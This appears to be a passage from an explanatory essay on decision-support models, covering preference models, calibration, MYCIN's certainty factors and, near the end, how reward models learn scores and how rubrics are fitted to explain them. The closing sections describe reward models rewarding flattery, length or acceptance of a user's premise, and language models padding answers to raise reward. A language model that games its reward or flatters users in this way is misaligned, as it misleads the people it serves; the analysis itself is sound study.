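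In another case Dawes mentions, 43 loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Linear models classified about 78% correctly, and the ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% correctly. A rule based on one reason can therefore do very well if somebody knows which reason to use.

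### Predicting what people will choose

Diagnoses and bankruptcy predictions can be checked against right answers, but a model of a shopper's preferences has to be tested on whether it predicts comparisons that were not used to build it. In a study at the University of Regensburg in Germany, 142 people ranked 18 skiing jackets and rated each from 0 to 100. They were recruited mostly through business students' websites and marketing classes. The jackets differed in price, waterproofing and four extras, such as ventilation zips.

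For each person, the researchers fitted an additive model and a lexicographic one to 16 of the jackets, then predicted the comparisons that involved either of the other two. They repeated this for all 153 ways of leaving out two jackets. The lexicographic model could put a particular price level above one extra and below another, much like Liu's graded priorities. The table shows how many comparisons each model got wrong.

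| Task | Additive model | Lexicographic model |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 16.1% | 18.7% |
| Rating | 15.2% | 20.3% |

The additive model did better on average, though by less than three percentage points for rankings. The lexicographic model predicted better for 50 people when they ranked the jackets and for 36 when they rated them. Only 16 people were in both groups, and about 13 would have been in both by chance. There was little sign that some shoppers are lexicographic by habit, so a program could not determine which model fits each user by asking them once.

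An earlier test by Yee and colleagues, published in 2007, favoured the lexicographic model. It used 32 smartphones with seven attributes, and the result may have arisen because people simplify more when they face more options. People may also use strict rules to shorten a long list and then make trade-offs among the remaining options. A decision-support system could do the same, using a list of essential properties to make the shortlist and a score to make the final choice.

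### Arguments compared with machine learning

*Argumentation Theory for Decision Support in Health-Care* (Longo and Hederman, 2013) compares several machine-learning methods with a program that reasons using arguments. Longo and Hederman interviewed an expert on breast cancer and turned her knowledge into 26 arguments about whether the disease would return after surgery. Some arguments support an outcome, for example that a large tumour suggests recurrence. Others undercut another argument, so a large tumour also defeats the argument that recurrence is less likely because the patient is young. They used the records of 286 patients as test data.

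In its most cautious form, the program accepted only the arguments it could defend without choosing a side in an unresolved conflict. It reached a conclusion for 8 of the 286 patients and was right about 7 of them.

To get an answer for everyone, Longo and Hederman scored the competing sets of arguments. Each argument has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, which measures how well its premise fits the patient. The strength of a set is the product of these degrees, multiplied by the share of the 26 arguments that it contains. For one patient in her forties, five arguments predicted no recurrence and two predicted recurrence:

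No recurrence: 0.9 × 1 × 0.97 × 1 × 0.6 × 5/26 ≈ 0.10

Recurrence: 0.6 × 0.5 × 2/26 ≈ 0.02

The program therefore predicted no recurrence. This method was right for 210 of the 286 patients, or 73.4%. But by the paper's count, 205 patients had no recurrence, so always predicting "no recurrence" would have been right for only five fewer.

According to the paper's abstract, the machine-learning methods performed as well as the arguments or worse. In the detailed results, two of these methods each beat the arguments in three of the six test set-ups, with a best result of 75.5%, while a neural network never reached 70%. One expert's arguments therefore performed about as well as methods trained on patient data, but neither did much better than always guessing the same answer. The result is also weak evidence for logic itself, because a numerical score determined the answer for nearly all the patients.

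### Readable models and black boxes

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that a readable model can often match a black box's accuracy on structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful in themselves, such as age or blood pressure. For high-stakes decisions, she wanted people to use the readable model instead of explaining a black box afterwards. She warned that such explanations may not be faithful to what the model computed, and *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) repeats this warning.

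In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on a US health survey of 442,067 people. The models had to identify people who had already had a heart attack. The readable model of most interest was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model like the one used for pneumonia. The table gives the AUC, the accuracy measure that the pneumonia researchers also used, for five of the models.

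| Model | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | readable | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine | readable | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | black box | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost | black box | 0.8439 |
| TabICL | black box | 0.8440 |

The best black box outperformed the boosting machine by 0.001, but it took about 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the boosting machine took a tenth of a second.

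The models behind these figures leave out two inputs used in earlier work, a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. Both may result from the heart attack that the model is supposed to detect. Including them raised every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the difference between the best and worst of the ten models, so the choice of inputs mattered far more than whether the model was readable.

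This strongly supports Rudin on one survey. But even plain logistic regression came close to the top, which suggests that the data contained few complicated patterns for a black box to find. *XNNTab* (2025) reports less even results. Its neural network, designed to be interpretable, beat standard readable models on nearly all the datasets tested. XGBoost matched the new network on two datasets and did slightly better on three. Using a standard readable model would therefore have lost some accuracy on most of these datasets, although the new network recovered much of it.

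The choice of readable model also matters. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, with no black boxes for comparison. Explainable boosting machines and methods that search for a formula were consistently the best at predicting quantities. No method had a stable lead in yes-or-no classification. Decision trees, the closest of the 16 to a logical model because each path through a tree is an if-then rule, were not among the leaders in predicting quantities.

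Rudin's claim does not extend to raw images, sound or free text. A pixel means nothing on its own, and a tumour can appear anywhere in a scan, so a model that gives each pixel a fixed weight is unlikely to recognise the tumour. Neural networks do much better because they learn to combine pixels into edges, shapes and eventually objects, but few people can interpret the features the networks learn along the way.

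People can sometimes turn an image into structured data that a formula can use. Dawes describes a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded several features of each biopsy, then rated its overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the recorded features did, so a simple formula could combine the features better than the doctors could.

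### Narrowing a utility function

A program can also use ordinal statements to limit the possible numbers without fixing them. The patient who must decide on an operation that usually cures but occasionally kills may be unable to name the exact odds at which he would be indifferent. Suppose, though, that he would accept the operation with a 90% chance of success and refuse it with a 60% chance. On a scale where death is 0 and recovery is 1, his present life then has a utility between 0.6 and 0.9. The program can recommend an operation with a 95% chance of success and advise against one with a 50% chance. At 75%, his answers do not show which choice he would prefer, so the program should ask him.

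Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, a paper that dates from the late 1990s, extend this idea to options with several attributes. Suppose a traveller cares about a quiet room (x₁), a restaurant (x₂) and a central location (x₃), where each x is 1 if the hotel has the attribute and 0 if not. Her utility function is

u = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + k₃x₃ + k₁₂x₁x₂ + k₁₃x₁x₃ + k₂₃x₂x₃ + k₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃.

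The terms with more than one x allow the attributes to interact, which a simple additive score cannot do. For instance, k₂₃ is negative if a hotel restaurant matters less to her in the centre of town. The program does not know any of the seven coefficients. It learns about them from statements such as "All else being equal, I would rather have a quiet room and no restaurant than a restaurant and no quiet room." This gives two inequalities, one for hotels outside the centre and one for central hotels:

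k₁ > k₂

k₁ + k₁₃ > k₂ + k₂₃

Further inequalities express that each attribute is always desirable. As with the traveller whose weights were only partly known, the program ranks two options only if every set of coefficients that fits her statements gives the same order, here by expected utility. Otherwise it reports that it cannot determine the order.

In Ha and Haddawy's own example, with the attributes named as above, the traveller can choose a quiet, central hotel without a restaurant or a gamble. The gamble gives her a 50% chance of a central hotel with a restaurant, a 30% chance of a hotel that is only quiet and a 20% chance of one that only has a restaurant. Her statement is enough to show that she should take the certain hotel, because it is better than every possible result of the gamble, whatever the probabilities. The method can also handle some cases in which the probabilities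 matter. For example, it can show that a 60% chance of a quiet hotel and a 40% chance of one with a restaurant is better than the same gamble with the probabilities swapped. But her statements are not enough to determine whether a hotel that is only quiet is better than an even chance of a hotel with all three attributes or one with none.

The method therefore answers part of the objection that an ordering is useless under risk. It still needs some numbers at the start, because an attribute with several levels, such as price, must have its own utility scale before the program can use it. If the user's statements contradict one another, no set of coefficients fits them all. The program can detect this, but Ha and Haddawy leave open how it should find the statement to drop.

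The calculation can also be slow. With eight attributes, there are 255 coefficients, and the worst-case time for Ha and Haddawy's algorithm grows with the 127th power of the number of inequalities. The algorithm spends much of this time describing the whole set of possible coefficients. To compare just two options, a program could instead use linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under such inequalities. Ordinary software can easily handle 255 unknowns.

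## What is lost in calibration

The advice about the operation depended on the patient's answers, which put the utility of his present life between 0.6 and 0.9, and on his doctors' estimate of a 95% chance of success. If only 55% of such operations succeed, the program will recommend one that he would refuse if he knew the true rate, even though it represents his preferences correctly.

Probabilities are calibrated if events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish several levels. At the weakest, the average stated risk of a disease only has to match its overall rate. At a stricter level, about 10 in every 100 patients with a stated risk of 10% must have the disease. At the strictest, the stated risk must match the observed rate for every possible combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster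 and colleagues regard as unattainable.

A common measure of the quality of probabilities is the Brier score,

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated probability for patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If a patient's true risk is q and the stated risk is p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

No forecaster can reduce the first term, because a patient with a risk of 40% may or may not fall ill. The second term is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating or understating a risk always worsens the expected score.

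The Brier score depends on the risks in the population as well as on the model's calibration. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated patients with known risks. In one population, a model that overstated risks by 0.1 typically scored 0.064. In another, with risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, even predicting the true risks gave a score of 0.167. A low Brier score therefore does not prove that a model is calibrated, and scores from different populations are not comparable.

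### Preferences have no outcomes

A derivation that ends in "treatment A is better than treatment B" gives no probability to calibrate. The same is true of many symbolic arguments about facts. Fox and Parsons, in *Arguing about beliefs and actions*, give the example of an argument from weight loss to cancer, marked with a single plus. The plus means that weight loss increases confidence in the diagnosis by an unspecified amount. Researchers could check the direction by finding out whether cancer is more common among patients who have lost weight, but they have no amount to check.

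Adding a number does not always help. An earlier patient gave his present life a utility of 3/4 based on an imaginary gamble. His answers to other questions might contradict that number, but no later event could show that it should have been 2/3.

Choices, however, are events, and a program can predict them. Developers usually train a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In the standard method, the predicted probability that they prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

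P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, it predicts 88%. Researchers can test the model's calibration by collecting new pairs for which it predicts about 73% and counting how often people prefer A. Doubling every score would leave all the rankings unchanged but turn 73% into 88%. If people prefer A 73% of the time, the doubled scores are overconfident, and nobody could discover this from the rankings.

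Even a calibrated prediction of choices does not measure how strong a preference is. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may order tea every morning. A program would be right to predict this with near certainty, although she would hardly mind if the café ran out of tea.

A prediction that a user has a 70% chance of choosing A can be calibrated if each user chooses A seven times out of ten, or if 70% of users always choose A and the others never do. In the second case, a program that advises one person should find out which kind of user she is. Even a perfect prediction of her choice would not show that the choice is good for her.

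### A label that hides two risks

Calibration matters most when a decision depends on whether a risk is above some threshold. Suppose that treating a sick patient gives 4 units of benefit and treating a healthy one does 1 unit of harm. If p is the probability that a patient is sick, the expected gain from treatment is 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.2.

A rule labels 100 patients "possible". Fifty of them have a risk of 0.1 and fifty have a risk of 0.4, but the doctor cannot tell from the label which patients are above the treatment threshold. If she treats everyone, the 25 sick patients gain 100 units and the 75 healthy ones lose 75, for a net gain of 25. If she could treat only the higher-risk group, 20 sick patients would gain 80 units and 30 healthy ones would lose 30, for a net gain of 50.

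Researchers could calibrate the label by following up these 100 patients. Since 25 turn out to be sick, they could replace "possible" with a risk of 0.25. This figure is calibrated for the group, but the doctor would still treat everyone. The table compares it with other stated risks. The AUC again measures how well the stated risks separate sick patients from healthy ones, with ties counting half.

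| Stated risks (lower-risk group, higher-risk group) | AUC | Expected Brier score | Patients treated | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4 (the true risks) | 0.70 | 0.165 | higher-risk group | 50 |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | everyone | 25 |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.1975 | nobody | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.205 | everyone | 25 |

A program that gives every patient a risk of 0.25 is calibrated but imprecise. One that gives the two groups risks of 0.05 and 0.15 separates them as well as the true risks do, but its probabilities are too low, so the doctor treats nobody. She cannot tell from the Brier score which error is worse for her, because risks of 0.05 and 0.15 score better than 0.3 and 0.6 but lead to a worse result at this threshold.

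### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN's developers wanted to attach a measure of uncertainty to the program's rules about infections. They first tried probabilities, then devised certainty factors, which range from −1 to 1. A certainty factor measures how much the evidence changes belief in a conclusion, not how probable the conclusion is.

Two positive certainty factors x and y for the same conclusion combine to give x + y − xy. The program multiplies factors along a chain of rules. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) illustrates this with Mr Holmes, whose neighbours phone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Dr Watson is a practical joker, so his call supports the alarm with a factor of only 0.5. Mrs Gibbons is more reliable, and her call has a factor of 0.9. Together the calls give 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. The rule from alarm to burglary has a factor of 0.99, so the factor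 for a burglary is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94.

Heckerman also gives probabilities for the same story. The probability of a burglary before the calls is 1 in 10,000, and the alarm has a 1% chance of ringing when there is neither a burglary nor an earthquake. After both calls, the probability of a burglary works out at about 1 in 600, so the calls have made the odds about 16 times as high. A factor of 0.94 expresses roughly that change, but a user who read it as a 94% chance of a burglary would be badly misled.

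As Clancey pointed out, many of MYCIN's factors also included a value judgement. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, gives the example of a rule that favours *Pseudomonas* over other bacteria that can infect burned patients, because *Pseudomonas* infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics. This is like raising a patient's risk figure from 0.1 to 0.4 because missing the disease would be dangerous. The patient may get the right treatment, but no follow-up study could show whether 0.4 was correct, and a doctor who also allows for the danger will count it twice.

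### Hidden assumptions

The developers originally defined certainty factors in terms of probabilities, but the definition did not fit their formulas. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a 1986 paper (Heckerman, 2013), shows that the definition makes belief depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose a conclusion has a probability of 0.4, and a doctor receives one piece of evidence with a factor of 0.7 and another with a factor of −0.5. The probability ends at 0.41 if she takes the favourable evidence first and at 0.76 if she takes it last.

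The definition can also rank diagnoses wrongly. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams compares a hypothesis whose probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9 with one whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis gets the higher factor.

Heckerman looked for a definition of certainty factors that had the properties the developers had wanted, such as independence from the order of the evidence. He proved that any such factor must depend on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. For MYCIN's formula, a likelihood ratio of λ above 1 corresponds to a factor of 1 − 1/λ. Dr Watson's 0.5 therefore corresponds to a ratio of 2, and Mrs Gibbons's 0.9 to a ratio of 10. Their combined factor, 0.95, corresponds to a ratio of 20, the product of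 the two ratios.

The formula thus gives the same result as Bayes' theorem when the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both if the conclusion is true and if it is false. Many researchers had avoided probability because simple Bayesian programs relied on unrealistic independence assumptions, but certainty factors relied on even stronger, unstated ones.

These assumptions are almost impossible to satisfy with three or more competing diagnoses. A patient without disease 1 may have disease 2 or disease 3. Among such patients, a symptom that makes disease 2 more likely than disease 3 changes which further symptoms to expect, so the symptoms are not independent.

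Heckerman describes two errors that result. First, if radio, television and newspaper reports of a disaster each have a factor of 0.5, they combine to give 0.875, even if all three journalists copied the same source. Second, if Mr Holmes's burglar alarm has sounded and he hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, he should think a burglary less likely, because the earthquake would explain the alarm. But a program that follows the rules from earthquake to alarm and from alarm to burglary will raise its figure for a burglary.

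He traces both errors to treating uncertain rules as logical ones. Someone who knows that two lines are parallel can conclude that they never meet, however she found out and whatever else she knows, but an alarm is evidence of a burglary only if nothing else explains it. This is a serious problem for the claim that people can edit a logical model one rule at a time, because adding a rule may require changing another whose conclusion is uncertain.

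Heckerman's remedy is a belief network, a graph whose arrows show which facts directly affect which others, with a small table of probabilities for each fact. An expert can draw the arrows before estimating any numbers, and people find it much easier to judge whether two facts are independent than to state a probability. In the completed network, learning of an earthquake lowers the probability of a burglary if the alarm is ringing, but not otherwise.

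### How much the errors mattered

MYCIN nevertheless gave good advice. Adams suggests that it escaped the theoretical problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. Its developers did find one serious fault in practice. Eight or nine supporting rules could raise the certainty of a conclusion to 0.999, but a single opposing rule with a strength of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199, just below the cutoff of 0.2, and MYCIN would ignore the conclusion. In about 1977 they changed the formula, and the same evidence now gave about 0.99.

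In 1979, two members of the MYCIN project tested how much the exact certainty factors mattered by rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale and rerunning ten meningitis cases. When they allowed only 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 as non-negative values, MYCIN's list of suspected organisms changed in five cases, but its choice of drugs changed in only one. With just 0, 1/2 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the drugs in three. One drug often works against many organisms, so an error in the diagnosis did not always affect the treatment.

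*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013) reports an experiment from the 1980s with Pathfinder, the program for lymph node diseases. The experiment compared simple Bayesian updating with odds-likelihood updating, a close relative of certainty factors, and with a method inspired by the Dempster–Shafer theory of belief. All three used the same expert's probability estimates. The expert then rated how well each method's output reflected his own beliefs about 24 difficult cases. Heckerman also determined the best diagnosis in each case from the expert's probabilities and judgements of how bad each misdiagnosis would be.

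| Method | Best diagnosis, out of 24 | Expert's rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 | 7.33 |
| Dempster–Shafer variant | 12 | 0.03 |

The expert preferred the simple Bayesian probabilities, although the evidence that they differed from the odds-likelihood ones was fairly weak (a significance level of 0.07). The two methods gave equally good diagnoses, with the same average harm from errors. In 20 of the 24 cases, at least 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so modest errors in the probabilities made no difference. Heckerman's book *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019, first published in 1991) also includes the earlier claim that simple Bayes diagnosed better than certainty factors, but that claim is stronger than these results support.

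The ratings also measure agreement with one expert, who may himself have been badly calibrated. To test calibration, researchers would have to compare the probabilities stated for many patients with the diseases those patients turned out to have.

### Learned scores can be miscalibrated too

A program can rank patients well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues compare QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. On data from two million British patients, the models ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risks. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, they would treat 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using QRISK2 and 206 using NICE Framingham.

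Researchers often fail to check for such errors. The review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* considers whether machine learning should replace the established risk scores in heart surgery. It reports that studies of machine-learning models in medicine omit calibration more often than any other performance measure. The established scores have an advantage because researchers have repeatedly checked them and updated their probabilities.

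Some training methods cause miscalibration directly. When few patients have a disease, developers often count each sick patient several times so that these patients have enough influence on the model. If 25% of patients are sick and each counts three times, sick patients carry half the weight in training, and the model's predicted risks will be too high unless someone corrects them. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* reports a model trained with such weights. It was excellent at distinguishing children with leg pain from those without, but its highest predicted risks were still too extreme after a correction.

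Readable models have no general advantage in calibration. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) splits the Brier score into one part for calibration and another for how well a model separates the cases. In its example, XGBoost, a black box, was slightly worse than logistic regression at separating cases but much better calibrated. A user who needed reliable risk estimates might therefore have chosen XGBoost, although selecting by AUC alone would have favoured the more readable logistic regression.

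### What recalibration repairs

Recalibration changes a model's predicted probabilities to fit observed outcomes. The simplest method raises or lowers all the risks together. Another also corrects their spread, using the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the risks are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* illustrates this with a model that gives some patients a risk near 100% when only 75% of them have the event, and others a risk near 0% when 25% of them do.

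Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, it overestimated the risks and had a calibration slope of 0.63. That slope alone would mean that a stated risk of 90% was really about 80%, and a stated risk of 10% about 20%. Re-estimating the model's weights from the Innsbruck data improved its calibration.

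Such corrections need data on outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. Hospitals differ and their patient populations change over time, so a correction that works at one hospital may fail at another or go out of date.

Other hospitals also need to know how inaccurate a published model's risk estimates are. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* reviews models that predict the course of peritonitis, an abdominal infection, in dialysis patients. Three studies assessed calibration in some way, but none reported the slope and average error that a hospital would need to correct the model. If a model gives a 60% risk that treatment will fail when the true risk is 30%, doctors may remove a patient's dialysis catheter unnecessarily, and she may permanently lose the option of peritoneal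 dialysis.

Recalibration cannot restore distinctions that a model does not make. In the treatment example, researchers could correct 0.05 to 0.1 and 0.15 to 0.4, which would raise the doctor's net gain from 0 to 50. The program that gives everyone 0.25 is already calibrated, and correcting that single figure would not help her decide which patients to leave untreated. The label "possible" has the same limitation. For a logical model, it is often easier to add missing probabilities than missing distinctions.

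### Readable scores with calibrated risks

A program can explain its reasons and still give probabilities, for example by adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios. Each finding then contributes a positive or negative weight, as Szolovits explains in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics*. In the burglary example, Dr Watson's call would be worth 0.3 points and Mrs Gibbons's 1 point. The total of 1.3 means that the odds that the alarm is ringing are 20 times as high as before. According to Heckerman, the Glasgow Dyspepsia program used such weights to explain its reasoning to users. If the findings are not independent, the total will be too high or too low, but researchers can correct this by comparing the totals with what happened to real patients.

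Simple whole-number points are easier still to use. Suppose a clinic gives patients 2 points for weight loss, 1 for being over 55 and 1 for pain after meals. It then records how many patients with each total have a certain disease. These figures are invented:

| Points | Patients | With the disease | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 4 | 50 | 25 | 50% |

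With the gains and losses from the earlier example, the doctor should treat patients whose risk is above 20%, which means at least 3 points. She can also write this as a rule without risks or points: treat patients who have lost weight and are over 55 or have pain after meals. This rule is as readable as any in a logical model, and the table shows why it includes these patients and not others.

The table also shows how to revise the rule when the values change. If a new side effect doubles the harm of treating a healthy patient, the threshold rises to one third, and the doctor should then treat only patients with all three findings. The table stays the same because it keeps probabilities separate from values, whereas MYCIN's certainty factors often mixed the two. But the table's figures are uncertain. The group with 3 points has only 100 patients, so their true risk could plausibly be anywhere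 from about 20% to 40%, and the case for leaving them untreated would be weak.

A rule could also use a probability from a neural network instead of a readable score, as in "treat if the risk is above 20% and the patient has no allergy to the drug". The doctor can follow every step of this derivation except the one that produced the risk. She has to rely on the network's record with earlier patients for that step.

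Risk estimates that are calibrated across all patients may still be wrong for an individual patient. The figure of 0.25 in the treatment example was correct for the 100 patients as a group but wrong for each of them. If the network's risks are calibrated overall but too high for young patients, the rule will overtreat them, and its derivation will look the same for them as for everyone else. The clinic can detect this only by checking calibration separately for young patients.

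## Written criteria drawn from learned preference scores

In the last example, a neural network estimated the risk of disease and a readable rule determined what to do about it. A network can also learn the preference itself. Reward models, which developers use to train language models, learn preferences from very large numbers of comparisons made by people. Researchers have tried using written criteria both to explain these models' scores and to replace them.

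### How comparisons become a score

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same request and ask people which answer they prefer. The reward model is a network that takes a request and one answer and produces a single number, s. The formula given earlier for turning two such numbers into a predicted preference is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It implies that the odds of people preferring answer A to answer B are e^(s_A − s_B).

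Differences between scores add up, so the odds multiply. If the model predicts odds of 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, it must predict 6 to 1 for A over C. The model therefore can't represent a cycle, such as when two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair instead of two thirds.

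Training lowers a penalty for bad predictions. For each pair, the penalty is

−log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer).

The penalty for a pair of answers is 0.69 if both have the same score, 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Developers adjust the network to lower the average penalty over all pairs.

The comparisons record which answer people chose but not why. Suppose that in every training pair, the answer with better sources is also the longer one. A network that rewards length then fits the data as well as one that rewards sources. Its builders may notice the difference only when a language model trained on the score starts to pad its answers. Schwarz's coffee drinker posed the same problem on a small scale, because the colour of the cup predicted every choice. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Interpreting Black Box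 Reward Models*, a post from OpenAI, that the training data are noisy and come from many sources, so a reward model can pick up labelling quirks or learn to reward flattery, though nobody intended either.

### Fitting rules to a preference network

Fitting readable rules to a network's output can show what the network has learned. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, did this for networks much smaller than a reward model. They surveyed 54 people about 100 popular Italian recipes and trained a separate network for each person. Each person sorted 21 recipes, which gave 210 pairs per person. For each pair, the network predicted which recipe the person preferred or that the person was undecided. The networks were right about 83% of the time on average.

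The researchers then used ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, to imitate the ten most accurate networks. ILASP outputs a short list of conditions, each with a penalty or bonus and a priority level. One typical list penalises stewing, penalises dairy products in first courses, and rewards difficulty, meat and vegetables. To compare two recipes, the program adds up the penalties and bonuses within each level and applies the lexicographic rule between levels.

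Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules agree with the network. Fossemò and colleagues measured it for rules meant to cover all recipes and for rules meant to explain a single comparison. To explain a single comparison, they made slightly altered copies of the two recipes, recorded the network's output for each copy and fitted rules to the results.

They also asked people to rate ingredients and cooking methods from 1 to 10. They rebuilt each list of rules, keeping its features but taking the weights and priorities from these ratings, and counted how often the rebuilt list agreed with the original.

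| What the rules cover | Fidelity to the network | Agreement with the person's ratings | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recipes | 74% | 61% | 4.9 |
| One comparison, large alterations | 66% | 62% | 2.6 |
| One comparison, moderate alterations | 86% | 64% | 1.4 |
| One comparison, small alterations | 97% | 59% | 1.1 |
| One comparison, tiny alterations | 98% | 58% | 1.0 |

The 98% fidelity is less impressive than it looks. When the copies barely differ from the original pair, the network can give more than 90% of them the same label, so almost any rule that favors that label will agree with the network. The figures also exclude the 5–10% of comparisons for which ILASP found no rule. As fidelity to the network rose from 86% to 98%, agreement with the person's own ratings fell from 64% to 58%.

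Fossemò and colleagues also fitted rules directly to people's choices, without a network in between. These rules predicted new choices with 77.5% accuracy. The networks averaged 83% over all users, and this test used the ten best, so the rules were less accurate by at least about five points, but they would not need a separate explanation. Fitting them took about 43 hours on average, compared with 16 minutes for the rules in the table's first row. A faster version took less than a minute and was 72% accurate.

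### When many explanations fit

More than one explanation can be perfectly faithful to the same model. In *PREF-XAI*, Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict, for example, which customers will leave a bank. They generated if-then rules and kept only those that agreed with the network on every case in the data to which they applied. A single case often matches many such rules. The user ranks a few of them by how useful she finds them, and the program infers an additive score from her ranking to rank the others.

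In one example, a network classified a tissue sample as benign, and more than a dozen rules matched the sample. Some used the size of the cells and others their shape or how they stick together. All the rules agreed perfectly with the network, so they could not be ranked by fidelity, though they can hardly all describe what determined the result.

A simulated user ranked ten of the rules. The score inferred from this ranking put all the rules in the user's true order except for three reversed pairs, but its weights were wrong. The simulated user gave a weight of 0.114 to how many cases a rule covers and only 0.003 to how much more common its conditions are among benign samples than among others. The inferred weights were 0 and 0.180. The two measures usually rise and fall together, so weighting the wrong one barely changed the ranking.

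Greco and colleagues used only simulated users, whose preferences had the additive form that the method assumes. Another risk with real people is that the program will select the explanation that best fits their expectations. A loan officer who prefers rules about income would see rules about income, even if the network relied just as much on the applicant's address.

### Searching for a rubric

Answers in ordinary language lack the fixed features that recipes have, such as the amount of meat, so researchers write the criteria for assessing these answers in words. A rubric is a written list of such criteria, and the judge that applies it is usually another language model.

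Sodhi and colleagues searched for rubrics that make a judge agree with OpenAI's reward models. Their method, ARGO, repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics.
2. A judge compares pairs of answers using each rubric, and the program measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's probabilities.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the rubric writer more likely to produce rubrics like the best ones.
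4. The program rewrites the writer's instructions in light of earlier attempts.

Rubrics derived from a reward model trained on ordinary users' choices reached about 76% agreement on new pairs. Rubrics fitted directly to those choices reached only about 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out some of the noise in the choices.

The rubrics revealed several faults in the reward models. One rubric for the ordinary users' model put concrete output above accuracy, describing such output as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also suggested that the model rewards answers that accept the user's premise. A rubric for a second reward model, trained on the choices of experts in the company's policies, emphasized accuracy and not inventing details more. A third reward model, for web pages, gave a higher score to a page with an attractive layout although its buttons were broken.

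### The unexplained remainder

A coin toss would agree with a reward model half the time, so 76% is about halfway between chance and full agreement. The other 24% could have several causes. Some disagreements may be near ties, where the reward model gives each response about a 50% chance of being preferred. In others, the judge may have misapplied a correct criterion. The reward model's scores may also depend on something that the rubric omits, or that matters only for some requests, since ARGO learns a single rubric for each domain.

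The agreement rate does not separate these causes, but the size of the score difference could help. A disagreement between the rubric and the reward model matters little when the scores are 0.1 apart, but when they are 3 points apart, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the higher-scored option is preferred 95% of the time, so the rubric has probably missed something important.

Reasons the rubric omits can also become more important during training. A language model learns to produce whatever raises the reward, including features the rubric does not mention. Its new answers may therefore contain more of these features than the answers on which the researchers measured agreement.

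The 76% may exaggerate how much the rubric explains. If a reward model always scores the longer answer higher, and the longer answer is also more accurate in 76 of 100 pairs, then the criterion "prefer the more accurate answer" agrees with the model 76% of the time, even though accuracy has no influence on its scores.

### Changing an answer to test a reason

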